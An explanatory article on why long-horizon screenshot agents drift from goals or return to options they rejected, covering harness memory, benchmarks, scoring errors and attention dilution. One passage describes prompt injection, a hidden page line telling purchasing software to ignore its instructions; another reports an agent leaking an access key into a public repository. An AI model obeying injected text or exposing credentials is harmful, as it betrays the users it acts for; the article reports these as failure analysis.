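# Goal drift and returning to rejected options in long-horizon LLM agents working from screenshots

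## What a screenshot agent is and what it means to go back on a decision

A screenshot agent is an AI model that operates a computer or phone by receiving images of the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. Because it uses the same interface as a person, it can operate software that offers no other means of access, such as an old desktop application or a supplier's web shop. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Xlang Lab, describes a model that receives only screenshots, without the code behind a web page, and responds with mouse and keyboard events. Other designs mix methods. OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs that operate the interface, and keeps the screenshot-and-click tool as an alternative.

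Many of the jobs people want to give these agents are long-horizon tasks, which require dozens to several hundred dependent steps. Over that many steps, an agent can reject an option for a good reason and still choose it later. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what the model receives at each step.

### The loop and its notation

The model does not touch the computer itself. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, takes the screenshots, carries out the clicks and selects how much of the past to pass back. A run goes like this:

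1. The user writes an instruction.
2. The harness captures the screen and sends the image to the model, together with the instruction and some part of the history.
3. The model writes out some reasoning and then an action, such as a left click at pixel coordinates (512, 742).
4. The harness carries out the action.
5. The harness captures the new screen and sends it to the model, which reasons and acts again.

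The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting an action, or when the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds. According to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the model can also request several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure.

Researchers write the loop as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the light of what the model has received. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, use the following form, apart from an extra term for examples retrieved from other tasks:

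$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, h_t, o_t)$$

At step $t$ the model samples an action $a_t$ given the instruction $I$, a history $h_t$ and the current screenshot $o_t$. In one such agent, $h_t$ holds at most the three most recent pairs of screenshot and action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the instruction into a goal $g$ and constraints $c$ and writes the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, o_t, g, c)$, where $h_t$ is an internal state that the agent keeps up to date. The paper also stresses that the screen shows only part of the situation, since relevant facts may be hidden, delayed or stale. A delivery date two clicks away, for example, is hidden. If the agent found that date earlier, and neither the instruction nor the current screen contains it, the date can affect the next action only through $h_t$.

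### Why old screenshots drop out

A model receives its input as tokens, each representing a piece of text or a patch of an image. All the tokens it receives at a given step make up its context. Each time the model produces a new token, a computation called attention weights the tokens in the context, so some influence the next word or click more than others.

Screenshots use up tokens quickly. Anthropic's *Vision* guide counts one token for every patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so a 1920 by 1080 screenshot uses 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens on current Claude models, and sixty of them use about 161,000. Smaller screenshots use between 1,000 and 1,800 tokens each, but even at that size a 200,000-token context fills up in well under 100 screenshots, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026). Some models accept far more tokens, but the history is sent to the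 model again at every step, which adds to the cost each time. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which trains a computer-use agent, gives the cost of both training and running the agent as a reason to shorten the history.

Most harnesses therefore use a history window, which is a fixed number of past screenshots or turns that they pass back to the model. Anthropic's suggested default keeps the latest three screenshots and clears older ones 25 at a time, replacing each with a short text placeholder. Anthropic warns that the agent loses anything outside this window, including what it has already tried. It considers this fine for tasks under about 50 actions and recommends adding a written summary of the conversation for longer ones.

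On the newest Claude models, removing an old screenshot also invalidates the reasoning the model produced after it. Anthropic now advises developers to avoid removing old screenshots when using them. Developers use smaller images and summaries instead.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, separates three properties that the literature often conflates. The horizon is the number of steps a task needs, context length is a property of the model, and long-term memory is a property of the whole system. A harness can complete a task of several hundred steps with a short context if it summarises aggressively enough, at some risk to correctness. A model with a very long context may still start each session with no memory of earlier ones.

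### A purchase that goes wrong at step 60

Suppose a company asks a screenshot agent to buy a piece of equipment at a good price, with delivery by 14 March. The agent searches a marketplace and opens the page of supplier A, which has the lowest price. At step 12, after two clicks, it finds the delivery date under the shipping details: 21 March. It writes that A delivers too late, rejects A and moves on to other suppliers. Over the next forty-odd steps, it compares specifications, opens more product pages and fills in the company's address. At step 60, the results list is on the screen again. Supplier A is listed first, with a "best value" label and no visible delivery date, and the agent orders from A.

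Most elements of the invented case are ordinary. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) follows UI-TARS, an agent that works from screenshots, as it looks for a camping product weighing 0.3 pounds. The agent opens three product pages to check the weight, returns to the results list after each, and adds the right item to the cart at step 8. *OpenWebRL* (2026) shows a visual web agent rejecting products that meet only some of the buyer's conditions. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) examined 427 runs of agents on graphical interfaces and found that cues such as discount banners, like the label in the invented case, often override the agent's deliberate reasoning and cut its exploration short. The invented case adds a longer gap between the check and the purchase. *FocusMem* (2026) describes a milder gap, in which an agent comparing the heels of two shoes depends on an observation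 from ten steps earlier, already outside its window of recent history.

The harness determines how much of step 12 the model still has at step 60. *Qwen-CUA*, *Beyond Task Completion*, *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) and *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) each describe a different rule for what to keep. The right-hand column below applies each rule to the purchase, assuming one screenshot per step and no summary.

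| Agent | What the harness passes back | What remains of step 12 at step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-CUA* | Up to 20 screenshots, with older ones replaced by placeholders ten at a time; all reasoning and actions | The written reason, without the page that supported it (the image goes at step 31) |
| *NorthCUA Technical Report* | A limited number of recent images; the text of actions and tool results | The actions, and the reason only if that text happens to include it |
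| *Beyond Task Completion* | A limited number of recent turns, reduced to action descriptions and tool calls | With a window of 48 turns or more, a trace of the visit to A's page without the reasoning; otherwise nothing |
| *AutoGUIWorld* | Five steps with screenshots, five more as one-sentence action descriptions | Nothing |

In all four, the agent may well still have the instruction, including the deadline, but it is missing the fact that connects the deadline to supplier A.

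### Goal drift and return to a rejected option

Goal drift happens when an agent's behaviour gradually departs from the goal the user gave it, even though nobody has changed that goal. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term in this sense and studied drift in text-only agents doing a simulated stock-trading job. Its main drift score compares two runs. If an agent puts 80 percent of its available budget into investments that fit its goal when left alone, and 60 percent when messages from colleagues and news reports push it away from that goal, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score depends only on what the agent buys, so it can be calculated without knowing what the agent "wants".

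A return to a rejected option is a narrower event, in which the agent takes an option it had earlier ruled out for a stated reason, without learning anything that removes that reason. The nearest published measurement is in *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), which counts how often language models propose rejected candidates again while trying to improve a system by choosing edits from a catalogue. The rate was about 0.3 before any intervention. That task has no results page or "best value" label, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a screenshot agent would order from A.

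The agent in the example has returned to a rejected option, but its goal has not drifted. It is still trying to buy the right equipment at a good price by 14 March, and its reasoning at step 60 may even mention the date. It has lost track of one fact about one supplier. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a broader term, behavioral state decay, for cases where known information stops influencing an agent's next decision.

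An agent can also drift without returning to a rejected option. Suppose the company orders thirty items, all due by 14 March. The agent opens the shipping details for each of the first ten, then only occasionally, and by the twentieth it just picks the cheapest supplier. It has stopped checking for the deadline, but it has never bought from a supplier it had turned down. Drift and a return can also happen together, if an agent that now buys on price alone goes back to A because A is cheapest. A final order from A is compatible with either history, so an investigator needs the reasoning and the earlier steps as well as the outcome.

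### When the same click means something else

Going back to A is sometimes correct. Suppose that at step 45 the agent finds an express service that would bring A's delivery forward to 12 March. Ordering from A is then a justified reconsideration, meaning that the agent reopens a decision because new evidence bears on the reason for it. The "best value" label is also new, but it doesn't justify going back to A because it has no bearing on the delivery date. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), which gives agents a tool for returning to an earlier state, makes a similar distinction in its instructions, which list actions that contradict verified findings separately from actions that rest on an assumption the agent now believes to be wrong.

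It also separately lists actions that repeat without progress. An agent that clicks "Confirm order" ten times while the page stays the same is in a loop, but it hasn't abandoned a decision, because it never settled on anything else in between.

An agent can also place the same order from A because it misreads the screen. Suppose it believes that it has switched on a filter for delivery by 14 March, but the box is unchecked. It then reasons correctly from that mistaken belief and treats every supplier on the list as eligible, including A. Choi and colleagues call this visual state misunderstanding, and give the example of an agent that enters a formula in the column for total hours instead of total earnings.

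In a misplaced click, the agent reads the screen and chooses correctly but clicks the wrong place. For example, it writes that it will buy from supplier B, but the click lands on A's button one row higher. Choi and colleagues assign this label only when the written reasoning names the correct target. The same rule is useful here. If the agent writes at step 60 that it will buy from B, it has not gone back on its decision about A, even if it clicks A's button.

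These errors are common enough that they could outnumber real returns in a careless count. Choi and colleagues had a language model label the failures of a screenshot agent built on GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. It found misread screens in 73.1 percent of tasks and misplaced clicks in 27.5 percent, with some tasks containing both. A return to supplier A would count as a cognitive failure, a third category that also includes misunderstood goals and premature stopping, so their figures don't measure how often returns occur.

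The remaining case is hostile text. A seller hides a line in a product page telling purchasing software to ignore its instructions and order from A, and the agent obeys, which security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's, and attacks of this general kind still succeeded against *Qwen-CUA* at a rate of 16.4 percent on the RedTeamCUA benchmark. This case can be hard to separate from the supplier example because, as Chen and colleagues point out in their work on securing such agents, a single screenshot can mix ordinary interface content with text meant to deceive. Still, a "best value" label contains no instructions, and such labels are so common that an agent that cannot keep to a decision after seeing one will have trouble on almost any commercial site.

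### Four explanations

The order at step 60 has four possible explanations. The rejection may be so far back in the context that it has too little influence on the choice. The agent may be copying its own past actions, opening the top result again because it has done so many times before. The current screen, which shows A in first place with a label beside it, may influence the agent more than the reasoning it wrote earlier. Or the reason for rejecting A may no longer be in the context because the harness or a summary left it out.

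## What long computer tasks show about lost decisions

Most of the public evidence on how screenshot agents behave over hundreds of steps comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Some of the newest benchmarks use tasks that take a person an hour or more. Agents often fail these tasks after finding the information they needed, so the tasks are a natural place to look for lost decisions. They are less useful for choosing between the four explanations, because benchmarks normally score only the agent's final output, not the steps that led to it.

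### Long workflows in OSWorld 2.0

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 108 workflows from office work, research, engineering and media production for *OSWORLD 2.0*. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for a task in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (single requests, such as a click) per task, compared with about 30 in the original. All the models worked from screenshots, but about a quarter of their actions were terminal commands, so the results don't only reflect work with a mouse and menus.

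The tasks run on a real desktop with copies of web services such as an email inbox, a bank and a team chat, which the researchers host so that every agent sees the same pages. In 10 tasks, new messages arrive mid-task and change what the agent has to do. In a few others, the agent has to notice that something is missing or inconsistent and ask a simulated user. A program then checks the final state of the files and websites against a list of checkpoints, 27.25 per task on average. Language models grade the more open-ended checkpoints, which make up 11.53 percent of the total score. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and otherwise earns partial credit.

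At release in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks within 500 steps and had an average partial score of 54.8 percent. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0 percent, but its partial score was fairly close, at 49.5 percent.

Newer models do much better. Snorkel AI, a data company and partner in the project, ranks Claude Opus 5 first on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with 44.33 percent of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.67 percent. A second row for the same model at the same setting lists 31.43 and 68.31 percent. The higher score may leave out some tasks, because no whole number of tasks out of 108 comes to 44.33 percent (43 out of 97 would). Steel.dev, which tracks agent scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7 percent completed and 77.9 percent partial credit, on modified tasks with modified grading. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra in a simulation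 that accounts for delays, at about 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev lists this as a partial score on a subset of the tasks.

Yuan and colleagues advise against comparing scores across releases of the benchmark, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even the agent with the highest of these scores completed fewer than half of the tasks.

The June results also show how completion rates change with task length. Annotators estimated how long each task would take a person, and the table gives the percentage of tasks that four models completed in each time range.

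| Expected human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The groups are small enough that a model with a true success rate of 16 percent would fail all 17 of the longest tasks about one time in twenty. But the drop appears in all four models, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. It is unclear whether newer models have the same trouble, because a model could complete 44 percent of the benchmark without completing any of the 17 longest tasks.

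### What goes wrong in these runs

Yuan and colleagues read the runs and found that agents dropped requirements in the instruction, such as a file format or a naming rule. Agents also overlooked messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. The researchers concluded that agents seldom failed because they couldn't click or write code. Agents also lost facts from early in a run before producing the final document, which the researchers attribute to agents keeping those facts only in their compressed reasoning.

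To measure these patterns, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label the runs of four models from written reports, and people verified the labels. The label "planning or goal drift" applied to 41.7 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, 48.1 percent of GPT-5.5's own, 53.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's and 81.5 percent of MiniMax M3's. This label is much broader than goal drift as defined earlier. It covers losing a constraint, working on the wrong file and following an inconsistent plan, as well as departing from the instruction. An agent that went back to supplier A might well receive it, but so might one that opened the wrong spreadsheet at step 2 and never noticed.

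Another analysis classified what the agents were doing in each window of five steps. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7 percent of the budget for every model. Verification, a separate category, accounted for 9.8 percent of activity. Goal drift rarely exceeded 2 percent, even though about half or more of the runs received the run-level goal drift label for most models. The two analyses are compatible if a brief lapse can send a run wrong and the agent then does ordinary, competent work that builds on the mistake. The order from supplier A would fit this pattern, since placing it takes only a click or two.

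### An expense claim and a leaked key

In one run that Yuan and colleagues describe in detail, the agent had to claim back the costs of a conference and a talk at Stanford. At step 9 it read the reimbursement policy, which gave the account code for each type of expense and the rules for attachments. At steps 97 and 102 it opened receipts for accommodation in San Diego and Menlo Park. It found the employee number in an old expense report at step 139, checked the charges against bank records at step 249, and wrote a script to assemble three supporting documents at step 274. It began filling in the new form around step 290 and submitted it at step 492.

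The claim scored 0.76 out of 1. Its small errors included a discrepancy in the location for the daily allowance and some images missing from the attachments. The agent had opened both accommodation receipts about 190 steps before it started on the form. An earlier finding could stop influencing an agent over a gap that long, and the researchers do say that exact details drifted before submission. But the score would be the same if the agent had misread the policy at step 9 and applied that misreading consistently to the end. The agent also never considered and rejected the correct location, so the case is closer to a lost fact than to a reversed decision.

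A run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 is easier to follow because the agent wrote down its reasoning. The task was to finish a machine-learning project and publish the code to a repository. At step 36, the agent printed a settings file containing credentials and wrote that they were "not relevant". At step 56, it opened a program with an access key written directly into the code and treated the key as a detail of how the program ran. At step 391, it looked at the published repository, saw that program in the list of files and concluded the work was complete. The run earned full marks for the task but failed a separate safety check because it leaked the key.

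By 335 steps before the end, the agent had seen everything it needed to avoid the leak. But it had never decided to keep the key out of the repository, so the leak didn't reverse an earlier decision. A note of its earlier conclusions would not have helped at step 391, since none of them identified the key as a problem. Better memory would therefore be of limited help in such a run, because the agent has to recognise that a fact matters before it can make a decision that needs remembering.

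The benchmark also includes cases where the agent should change its mind. In a purchase-order task, a manager's rules cap hardware at $1,000. While the agent is filling in the form, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the cap to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor. An agent that had rejected a $1,500 item because of the old cap should then reconsider it. The agents tended instead to keep following outdated rules. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, kept the workbook in order but missed a late approval for one purchase. A method that counted every return to a rejected option as a failure would penalise agents that handled this task well.

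### Scoring the steps as well as the result

Scoring only the final state of a run doesn't show where it went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides 305 desktop tasks, which agents again carry out from screenshots, into 2,814 subgoals, each dependent on earlier ones. Human annotators spent more than 5,000 hours going through recorded runs step by step, marking which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. To score further models, the researchers use a language model as the judge. It gets a subgoal's final status right 94.1 percent of the time, close to a second human reviewer's 95.6 percent, but it is considerably worse than people at telling whether a single step made progress.

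Claude Opus 4.8 completed all feasible subgoals in 77.7 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 75.7 percent. In one task, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but, according to the step labels, at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. It is hard to say how common such detours are. Of Opus 5's steps aimed at a feasible subgoal, 86.5 percent made progress, but this figure leaves out steps aimed at no subgoal.

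These labels are more useful than a final score for studying lost decisions, because they show when an agent leaves a subgoal and when it resumes it. But they don't show which options the agent has rejected, since a subgoal is something the user wants done and an option is one of several ways to do it. If the subgoal is "order the equipment", clicking supplier A's button and clicking supplier B's are both attempts at it. Even if the annotators correctly marked A's order as failing to complete the subgoal, the labels would not show that the agent had ruled out A at step 12.

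*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 repetitive tasks of roughly 50 to 200 steps, such as entering a pile of receipts into an expense report. Agents can work from screenshots, a text description of the interface, or both. Because all the receipts go into the same report, putting one in the wrong field can displace a later one, and one wrong amount makes the total wrong.

Wu and colleagues used a coordinating program to split each task into one subtask per item and give the subtasks to separate agents, so that each had only a short piece of work to keep track of. This did not help much, because mistakes by the earlier agents carried over to the later ones. At least some of the difficulty of long tasks therefore comes from mistakes left in the files and forms rather than from long histories, and those mistakes stay until somebody corrects them, however good the agent's memory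 is. A single human demonstration of how to handle an item did improve performance.

### How reliable the verdicts are

All of this assumes that a run marked as a failure did fail. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 such runs from five benchmarks, 57 from a corrected version of the original OSWorld and the rest from web benchmarks. Two language models reviewed every run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

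They found that 15.3 percent of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.4 to 22.0 percent. In 16 runs the scoring program rejected a valid solution. In another 7 the task was broken. One required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information, and others depended on web searches that ended in an error or a CAPTCHA. There was too little evidence to judge 5 more runs, which left 122 genuine failures.

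Dong and colleagues didn't audit runs from OSWorld 2.0, but their figures can be used to estimate how much scoring errors might matter there. If OSWorld 2.0's scoring program also rejected valid solutions in 10.7 percent of the runs it marked as failures, Claude Opus 4.8's true completion rate would have been about 29 percent instead of 20.6, and most of the failures would remain. The actual error may be smaller, since Yuan and colleagues looked for wrongly rejected solutions before release. The program could also have accepted invalid solutions, but the audit can't be used to estimate how often because it left out runs marked as successes.

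In 36 of the 122 genuine failures, the largest group, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show no results. In another 20, the agent got stuck in a planning loop. Only 2 failures were attributed to losing information from earlier in the run.

This is some evidence that lost decisions are not a major cause of failure, at least in shorter tasks. But the count of 2 could easily be too low. The reviewers recorded only the earliest decisive failure in each run, so a later reversal wouldn't appear, and the two language models agreed only moderately on the causes. Tasks in the original OSWorld also take about 30 actions, so few would run long enough to show whether an agent loses a decision from step 12 by step 60.

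When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of the language models reviewing the runs changed its verdict on 12 runs and the other on 13. Anyone searching logs for returns to rejected options would probably need the screenshots too, since the agent's text may not describe what the page showed.

### Small errors over many steps

Success would fall with length even if agents never forgot anything. Suppose every step of a task has to go right, each step succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent of one another, and the agent never repairs one. The probability of completing $n$ steps is then

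$$P = p^n$$

An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step completes a 30-step task 74 percent of the time, but a 300-step task about 5 percent of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). Its success rate falls even though it is as reliable at step 300 as at step 1 and has lost no decisions.

Published scores allow a rough estimate of how much compounding errors could explain. According to Yuan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5 percent on the corrected version of the original OSWorld. Over 30 steps, that corresponds to a reliability of about 99.4 percent per step. On OSWorld 2.0, the same model averages 190.5 steps per task when it takes one action at a time. At the same reliability per step, it would complete about 32 percent of the tasks, but it completed 18.5 percent. On these assumptions, compounding accounts for most of the drop between the two benchmarks, and the remaining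 13 or so points could come from lost decisions, harder software, stricter scoring or other differences.

These assumptions are too simple, because agents do repair some of their mistakes. If the agent in the first example caught and fixed half of its errors, its success rate over 300 steps would rise from 5 to about 22 percent. This suggests that agents fail more often than they need to because they spend only a small share of their effort on recovery and repair.

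Errors also aren't independent. If Opus 4.8 had failed checkpoints independently, it would have needed to pass roughly 94 percent of them to complete 20.6 percent of tasks, which have about 27 checkpoints each. Its partial score was only 54.8 percent, so its failures must come in clusters, either because one mistake makes it fail several checkpoints or because some tasks are too hard for it from the start. An early decision that the agent later reverses could produce such a cluster, but so could an early misreading of the instructions.

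Length isn't the only thing that makes these tasks hard. Among tasks that people can finish in under 30 minutes, 44.4 percent were still hard for the agents, with an average partial score below 0.3. In a hotel-booking task, a moving advertisement covered the page. An agent could find the close button in its screenshot, but the advertisement would move before the agent clicked, a problem that more memory would not fix.

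Completion rates by task length can't show whether errors merely compound or agents lose their earlier decisions, but where the errors occur can. If errors merely compound, a choice at step 250 should be no more likely to go wrong than an equally difficult choice at step 10. If agents lose their earlier decisions, errors should become more common as more steps pass after the relevant finding, and they should mostly affect matters the agent had already settled.

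### The missing count

None of these benchmarks counts how often an agent returns to an option it rejected, and there seems to be no published count for screenshot agents elsewhere. Such a count would need to record when and why the agent rejected the option, when it took the option anyway, and whether anything it saw in between removed the reason for rejecting it. In the supplier example, a final-state check would find the same order with the wrong supplier whether the agent had rejected that supplier and returned to it or had never opened the shipping details.

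Yuan and colleagues have released their agents' runs, and a researcher could use them to count how often an agent chose an option it had earlier ruled out in writing. Logs of agents that play games from screenshots might be even more useful, because a game tends to offer the same routes and items many times. Without such a count, the evidence for each of the four explanations has to come from narrower experiments, many of which use agents that read only text.

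## First explanation: the decision is too far back in the context

On this explanation, the note the agent wrote at step 12 rejecting supplier A is still in the context at step 60, but so many tokens have followed it that it barely affects the next click. This requires only a long run and a harness that keeps the note.

As a run gets longer, more tokens compete for the model's attention, which researchers call dilution. The context distance, meaning the number of tokens between the note and the model's current choice, also increases. The two grow together in an ordinary run, so most studies measure their joint effect.

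### The arithmetic of dilution

A model contains many attention heads, small units that each run the attention computation separately. For every new token, a head gives each earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The attention share of a passage $D$ is the sum of the weights on its tokens, $\pi_D = \sum_{j \in D} a_j$. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked this sum for the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a chat.

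Suppose the note about supplier A is 60 tokens long and every token receives the same weight. Steps 13 to 60 add 48 screenshots. *CoMemo* (2025), which proposes a design for vision-language models, puts a high-resolution image at about 2,000 tokens, in line with the figures for Claude. Leaving out everything before the note and any text after it, the note's share at step 60 is

$$\frac{60}{60 + 48 \times 2000} = \frac{60}{96{,}060} \approx 0.06\%$$

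One screenshot after the agent wrote the note, the note's share was 2.9 percent. It has since fallen by a factor of nearly fifty, although the full note is still in the context.

The decision's share of the context depends heavily on what the harness keeps. If it keeps a 60-token note from every step since step 12 but only the latest three screenshots, the note recording the decision takes up 60 of 8,880 tokens, or 0.7 percent. Dilution is therefore most plausible when the harness keeps many screenshots along with the agent's text. If the harness discards the text, no note is left to dilute, and the fourth explanation applies instead.

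Real attention is far from uniform. Because the formula exponentiates the scores, a token that scores 5 points higher than another receives about 148 times its weight. If all 60 tokens of the note scored 5 points higher than the screenshot tokens, their share of attention would be 8.5 percent instead of 0.06 percent. A model can therefore find a short note in a very long context if it computes high scores for the note's tokens. Supporting this explanation requires evidence that models often fail to do so when it matters.

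Some papers simply assume this explanation. *StateGate* (2026), which proposes a method for writing agents' instructions, assumes that as the context grows, the probability of an agent acting on a given statement never rises and tends to zero. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a robot arm whose controlling model receives a new image with every observation. By the time the arm nears an obstacle, the instruction to avoid it is tens of thousands of tokens back in the context. The paper argues that a stronger model doesn't remove this problem, and it proposes storing the obstacle's position outside the context and checking each planned movement against it.

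### Whether screenshots crowd out text

Nearly all the tokens in the supplier example come from images, so it matters how much attention an image token receives. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured this in models answering questions about pictures, dividing the average attention on a text token by the average attention on an image token. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ratio was 2.3 in the first two layers and 33 in the last two. The images still received 54.4 percent of the attention in those last layers because they had so many more tokens.

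If each text token drew 33 times as much attention as an image token, a 60-token note would attract about as much attention as a 2,000-token screenshot. With one such note and one screenshot per step, the note rejecting supplier A would receive about 1 percent of the attention at step 60, roughly 17 times its share under uniform attention. Image tokens therefore dilute a written decision much less than the same number of additional text tokens.

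The gap may widen as screenshots accumulate. When Wu and colleagues repeated the audio tokens in an audio model's input ten times, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 8.7, which suggests that redundant tokens mostly take attention from one another. Successive screenshots of the same shop are also largely redundant, but the researchers didn't run this test with images.

These figures come from single questions, not long runs. For screenshot agents, *Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Efficient High-Resolution GUI Agents* (2026) has the closest measurement. It found that attention to past screenshots concentrates on the latest one or two and fades with age. By step 60, the screenshot of A's shipping details would probably have little influence even if the harness had kept it. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether attention to the agent's written notes fades in the same way.

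Other work suggests that images can interfere with one another as well as take up room in the context. In *How Long Can Unified Multimodal Models Generate Images Reliably?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model BAGEL produce illustrated stories of 40 images. Quality collapsed after about 20 to 25 images at all three resolutions tested. At around 150,000 tokens, quality was still good in a story with 17 large images but had collapsed in one with 30 smaller images, so the number of images mattered more than the number of tokens. In a related test, the one relevant earlier image's share of the attention on past images fell from about 50 percent to about 4 percent after the researchers added irrelevant images.

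It is unclear how much of this applies to screenshot agents. Chen and colleagues attribute BAGEL's collapse to details from old images leaking into the one it was generating, but an agent that writes text and clicks doesn't generate images. In a reading task, *COHERENCE* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of exactly correct answers fell by about 4.5 percentage points with each additional image. But the task was to match images with the right pieces of text, which probably gets harder with more images however good the model's attention is.

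Screenshots contain a lot of text. *Text or Pixels?* (2025) found that giving models a passage as an image instead of as text used roughly half as many tokens, with about the same accuracy. A results page full of product names and prices may therefore distract the agent from its notes more than its token count suggests, though the paper didn't test contexts of tens of thousands of tokens.

### Finding a fact and using it

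If distance alone made information unusable, models should fail to find facts buried in long texts, and early long-context models did. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), researchers found in 2023 that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of the input and often missed it in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Claude 2.1 recalled only 27 percent of sentences planted in a long document.

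Later models mostly don't have this problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 could find a planted sentence anywhere in a million-token context. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found no middle effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions. Such a model should easily retrieve supplier A's delivery date at 96,000 tokens if asked for it.

However, nobody asks the agent about the decision at step 60. In a planted-sentence test, the question closely matches the sentence, so the model has an obvious reason to give that sentence a high score. The agent has to connect, without being prompted, the price and "best value" label on the results page with a note about shipping. *SCOUT* (2026) cites benchmarks where such tasks are still difficult. In one, accuracy dropped sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information was only implicit. In another, models failed when they had to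 combine evidence from different parts of a document. Both benchmarks use text, and newer models may well do better.

Position could still matter for models that process images. According to *CoMemo*, vision-language models tend to focus on the beginning of the context and the most recent tokens. In the supplier example, the user's deadline is at the beginning and the "best value" label is at the end. The rejection of A is about a fifth of the way through, where, on this account, the model would tend to pay less attention to it.

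### Instructions that fade during a conversation

Li and colleagues provided some of the first evidence that models gradually stop following text that is still in their context. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round they replaced one message with a test question and used a short program to score the answer, for instance by estimating how likely it was to be French.

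Averaged over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less within the eight rounds. It also began to adopt the other chatbot's instructions. GPT-3.5 was steadier but still lost about 10 percent. These are old models and the experiment used only text, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current agents.

The researchers then measured how much attention one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt. The prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were uniform, the share would instead decline smoothly with every new token, regardless of who wrote it. Li and colleagues attribute the drops to text from outside the model, which introduces content unlike the system prompt, whereas the model's own replies stay close to it. If that is right, screenshot agents could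 be especially vulnerable, because they receive a new image at every step.

Li and colleagues are careful to call the relationship between falling attention and falling adherence a co-occurrence. They also measured the two in models of different sizes. To find out whether more attention would help, they designed split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share directly. It replaces the share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, by rescaling the weights:

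$$a'_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\, a_j & \text{inside the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\, a_j & \text{everywhere else} \end{cases}$$

The weights still add up to 1, and a smaller $k$ gives a stronger boost. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.06 percent would become 2.5 percent.

Stronger boosts made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions better but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, although repetition worked better late in the conversation.

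The method would be harder to use on an agent's decisions than on a system prompt. A system prompt is always in the same place, so the software can find the tokens to boost. The rejection of supplier A is one note among dozens, and at step 12 nobody knows that step 60 will depend on it.

### How fast a prompt fades

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured the fading more precisely. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes at each token. Because the text after the prompts was identical, any difference between the hidden states had to come from the prompts.

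The difference shrank approximately as a power of the number of tokens $t$ since the prompt:

$$\delta(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

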